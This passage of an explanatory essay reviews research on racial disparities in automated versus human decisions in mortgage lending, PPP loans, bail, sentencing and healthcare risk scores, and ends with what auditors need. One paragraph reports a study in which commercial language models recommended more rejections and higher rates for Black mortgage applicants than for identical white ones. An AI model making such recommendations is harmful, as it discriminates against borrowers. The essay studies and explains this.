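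Removing the face-to-face meeting therefore did not reliably eliminate the gap in rates. A lender's software may charge more to people who seem unlikely to shop around, or in places with few competitors, even if nobody dislikes the borrowers. This could explain the larger gaps in minority neighbourhoods, though there are other possible explanations. Traditional lenders also use pricing software, so this isn't a clean comparison of people with machines.

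*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) offers a closer comparison for rejections. It uses confidential application records to compare the lender's decision with an automated underwriting system's recommendation for the same applicant. The system is software that assesses a mortgage application without information about race.

The software approved minority applicants less often. These applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. These and similar risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' own rejections, leaving a difference of 1 to 2 percentage points. Some of that difference came from information that the software had and the researchers did not. Lenders' unequal treatment of similar applicants therefore accounted for at most one or two extra rejections per 100 minority applicants,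 and most of the gap would have remained at a bank that always followed the software's recommendations.

Comparing only applicants with similar credit scores does not show whether the software's criteria are fair. The score itself could have a disparate impact if it penalises people for having less family money to fall back on.

The most favourable evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made $806 billion in federally guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The lenders bore no credit risk but could decide which firms to serve. *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Black-owned firms were least likely to get these loans from small and mid-sized banks, where staff had the most room for subjective decisions.

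Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. This pattern might reflect where the owners chose to apply. Stronger evidence is that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own loan processing. Comparing the same bank before and after automation removes many other differences, though a bank might also have turned to smaller firms once its larger customers had received their loans.

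Howell and colleagues identify three causes. Automation made small loans cheap enough to process, let banks reach firms far from their branches, and removed employees' biases from the decision. The first two would help any small firm, regardless of who owned it. Because the government had guaranteed the loans, the software only had to process paperwork, not predict who would repay. The study is therefore better evidence for automating a procedure than for relying on a model to judge people.

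Adding a language model to mortgage underwriting can introduce direct discrimination that was absent from older software, which never received the applicant's race. Bowen, Price and colleagues gave leading commercial models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones (Public Citizen, *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*). The researchers also reported that a simple change could reduce the bias (*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find*, 2024). Those models are now obsolete, and the hiring audits suggest that a fix that works in a short test may fail in a company's real system.

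### What a jailed defendant would have done

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides at a hearing that lasts a few minutes whether to release the defendant before trial. The judge is supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Researchers cannot run an ordinary audit study of these decisions because they cannot send invented defendants through a hearing. But the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to infer how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

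Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to compare human and algorithmic decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved. They use a prediction model to select the 10 riskiest of those 90 for jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 misbehave, its selection was better. The researchers can make this comparison without guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

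In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct by up to about 25 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to about 42 percent fewer people with no more misconduct. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) examined whether judges released Black and white defendants at different rates when both would have behaved the same way if released. The following example uses invented numbers to show roughly how their method works.

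1. Judges who release 75, 85 and 95 percent of Black defendants find that 20, 22 and 24 percent of those they release misbehave.
2. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 25 percent. That is the estimate for all Black defendants, including those whom judges jail.
3. The judge who releases 75 of 100 sees 15 of them misbehave. Since about 25 of the 100 would have done so, she has jailed 10 who would have misbehaved and 15 who would not.
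4. She has therefore released 60 of the 75 people who would have behaved well, or 80 percent. The researchers repeat the calculation for white defendants and compare.

The second step is the weak point because it assumes that the line continues. Arnold and colleagues tried several ways of extending the line and got similar results.

New York judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. On the most conservative estimate, the gap was still 4.2 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87 percent of judges discriminated against Black defendants in this sense. The gap was larger among stricter judges and among those who saw fewer Black defendants. Its causes included both racial bias and accurate inferences from group averages.

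When the researchers compared only defendants with similar criminal records and charges, the 4.2-point gap shrank by 0.7 points. A judge who relies on those records may be passing on the effects of unequal policing, in which case adjusting for them hides part of the disparate impact. Adjusting for credit scores can hide disparate impact in the same way.

#### The same test for a model

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method in a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), to a machine-learning model that they had trained on New York cases without using race. They set it to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the judges' average release rate. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference was 77 percent of the overall racial gap in its recommendations.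 A simpler model resembling a widely used bail score produced similar results.

On these figures, the model discriminated nearly twice as much as the judges, even though race had been removed from its inputs. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because 4.2 points is the lowest of the researchers' estimates for judges. The model's gap also came mainly from defendants who would have misbehaved if released. Among them, it recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. The gap among defendants who would have behaved well was therefore smaller than 8 points.

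This model can be worse than judges even though Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model could reduce racial disparities, because the two studies used different measures. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at who was jailed, while Arnold and colleagues compared people who would have behaved alike. The designer also chooses what to predict and where to set the cutoff for release, with or without considering racial disparities. It makes little sense to ask whether "the algorithm" is fairer than a judge before the designer has made those choices.

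### Judges who can overrule the score

Both bail models ran only in simulations, where every decision followed the recommendation. Real courts usually let the judge disagree.

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version used from March 2011 to July 2013 was a questionnaire that assigned points to certain answers, with a total of 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The state required judges to consider the score but let them depart from it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, and would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

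A 2019 study found that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black, according to The Intercept (2020). Megan Stevenson, who researches these tools, told the magazine that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants, but that "for Black defendants, it was interpreted as a signal of higher risk". The label covers scores from 6 to 13 points, which leaves judges plenty of room to interpret it differently for different defendants.

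In a study of sentencing in Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk score but departed from it in systematic ways. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that judges followed the score's lenient recommendations more often for white defendants. Following the score in every case would have removed that difference, but they estimated that it might have slightly increased racial disparities overall, because the scores themselves differed by race.

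Some overrides are sensible. Kentucky's questionnaire treated the lack of a permanent address as a sign that someone would miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright ran the state's branch of the Bail Project, a charity that helps people get back to court, and said that her homeless clients did return to court. A judge who knew that a defendant had such help would have good reason to ignore the points.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how often judges' extra knowledge improves on a risk score in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used one. They compared the rate of defendant misconduct under each judge with the rate the score alone would have produced while releasing the same share of people. They kept the share equal because a judge who releases more defendants will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. To estimate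 how jailed defendants would have behaved, they too extrapolated from lenient judges.

When judges overrode the score, they raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better than it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

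The better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the score about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the score lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants.

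"Keep a human in the loop" is therefore poor advice without some idea of which human to keep. A court with enough cases could measure which judges' overrides improve decisions, learn from those judges and limit the others' discretion. Dropping overrides altogether would be unwise, because the best decisions in the study came from a person using a score.

### Why one score cannot pass every test of fairness

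Arnold and colleagues call a score discriminatory if it treats people differently by race when they would behave the same way. Another reasonable test is calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. If 60 percent of white defendants with a high score would miss court, then 60 percent of Black defendants with that score would too. When the groups' underlying rates of missing court differ, a score generally cannot pass both tests.

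Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in group A would miss court if released, and 30 of 100 in group B. The score is calibrated, so in both groups 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent of people with a low one would miss court. The court jails everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 30 would miss court | 25 people, 15 would miss court |
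| Low score | 50 people, 10 would miss court | 75 people, 15 would miss court |
| Jailed although they would have attended | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Released although they would miss court | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Among people who would return to court, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be jailed needlessly as those in group B. To give both groups group A's error rates, the court would have to jail about 46 people in group B, only 49 percent of whom would have missed court. A high score would then mean a 60 percent risk of missing court in group A and a 49 percent risk in group B.

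No cleverer model escapes this unless it predicts perfectly. Let *p* be the share of a group who would miss court, *v* the share of its high scorers who would, and *m* the share of its absconders who get a low score. Then

$$\text{share of reliable people jailed} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the left-hand side must differ too. Researchers published proofs of such conflicts in 2017, after a dispute over a bail score called COMPAS in which both sides could be right. Journalists at ProPublica had claimed that it made more false alarms about Black defendants, and its maker had replied that its scores were equally accurate for both races.

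The arithmetic applies equally to a judge who sorts people into "jail" and "release", so it gives no reason to prefer judges. The score in the table discriminates heavily against group A by the standard of Arnold and colleagues, even though nobody gave it bad data. Part of the 8-point gap in the New York results may also come from this arithmetic, and removing that part would mean giving up calibration.

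The underlying rates of misconduct can reflect policing as well as behaviour. The New York research counts being arrested again as misconduct, and where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more of the people there. It therefore makes sense to check whether the model is predicting the right thing before arguing about which test of fairness to use.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

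Hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such commercial system, which affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the system gave the same score.

The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for need. Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and heart disease, but one runs up $10,000 in bills and the other, who struggles to get appointments, runs up $6,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second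 patient as less in need.

This model predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so a check of its accuracy on costs would have found nothing wrong. It was calibrated across the two groups for cost, the outcome its developer had chosen, but not for illness, the outcome that mattered.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same patients to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A score that no longer relied on cost alone reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

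The repair was fairly easy because the hospital already had a better measure of need in its records, a count of chronic conditions. Even that count is flawed, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who cannot get appointments have fewer diagnoses. A bail court has no record of offences the police never noticed, so it cannot replace rearrest with actual offending. It could at least predict missed court dates separately, since those depend less on where police patrol.

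#### Correcting the inputs

A developer who must use an imperfect target can still adjust the model's inputs. In New York, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A model that adds points for convictions will therefore give Black defendants higher scores, on average, than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

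Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, propose measuring that difference for every input and subtracting it. Suppose Black defendants average half a conviction more than other defendants who would behave the same way. The developer subtracts half a conviction from each Black defendant's count before training. If each conviction adds four points to the score, this removes a two-point gap.

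A conventional model, which ignored the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Adjusting for the missing outcomes removed the gap and reduced the model's squared error by 12.1 percent. Fairness and accuracy often conflict, but here correcting one statistical problem improved both.

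The adjustment is legally risky because it uses race openly. Arnold and colleagues warn that a court might treat it as direct discrimination, while the unadjusted model might have an illegal disparate impact. With federal agencies retreating from disparate-impact cases, a cautious organisation may well choose the unadjusted, race-blind model despite its racial gap.

### Whether software is easier to audit than people

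Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A loan officer may hide her reasons or not know them, and nobody can replay her decision with a different applicant. A developer has to choose an outcome to predict, cases to train on and inputs to allow, and each choice can leave a record that a court can examine. An auditor can also run an application through the finished model, change one detail and run it again to see whether the result changes. The argument depends on the law making organisations keep these records and hand them over.

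Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst stress that data mining can inherit and conceal discrimination. As in hiring, a model trained on prejudiced decisions can learn the prejudice and still look accurate. A badly chosen target or an unrepresentative sample can also make a model discriminate without anyone intending it. Victims may then struggle in court because the company can show that its model predicts its target accurately. A company that does intend to discriminate can use the same process to hide its intent.

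The health-care score fits both accounts. It reproduced unequal access to care for years while appearing accurate. But once Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and the patients' health records, they could trace most of the problem to one design decision and test alternatives on the same patients. Correcting thousands of doctors who each underestimated Black patients' needs would have been much harder.

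The bail research makes human decisions look less opaque than Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein suggest. Arnold and colleagues estimated how much individual judges discriminated without knowing what any of them was thinking. But they needed a huge number of cases, assigned to judges near-randomly, which few banks or employers could supply. They could also measure the judges' discrimination far more easily than they could say how to stop it, whereas for the model they could list which inputs raised Black defendants' scores and adjust each one.

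Barocas and Selbst are right that even a good-faith inspection of a model may not reveal discrimination. The New York model's code does not mention race. Researchers found the 8-point gap only by combining the model's recommendations with each defendant's race and an estimate of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

| What the auditor needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The target and how the developer measured it | A score for cost passes as a score for illness |
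| People's race, disability and other protected traits, even if the model never uses them | Nobody can compare groups |
| Each person's inputs and score | The auditor may find a gap but not its cause |
| An independent measure of the outcome, such as health records | The model passes a test based on its own biased target |
| Outcomes for some people whom the system would normally reject | Wrongful rejections stay invisible |
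| A working copy of each version of the model | The auditor cannot change one detail and run a case again |
| A log of what staff did after seeing the score | The audit misses unequal overrides, as in Kentucky |

Records of disability are often incomplete. Finding out whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans may cost money, since a lender without lenient loan officers whose approvals it can learn from would have to approve a few risky applicants at random.

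Companies hold most of the other items and have good reasons to keep them private, including customer privacy and lawsuits. Uber would not disclose how often drivers cancelled on blind riders, and a court let Workday withhold its bias tests. A regulator could require companies to let approved researchers work with the records on a secure system, which would protect customers without leaving companies to audit themselves.

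The source code, which companies often guard most closely, may matter least for finding racial gaps like these. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores and the patients' records, and Angelova and colleagues needed the scores and the judges' decisions. Investigators need the code when they suspect a programming error, like the 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system.
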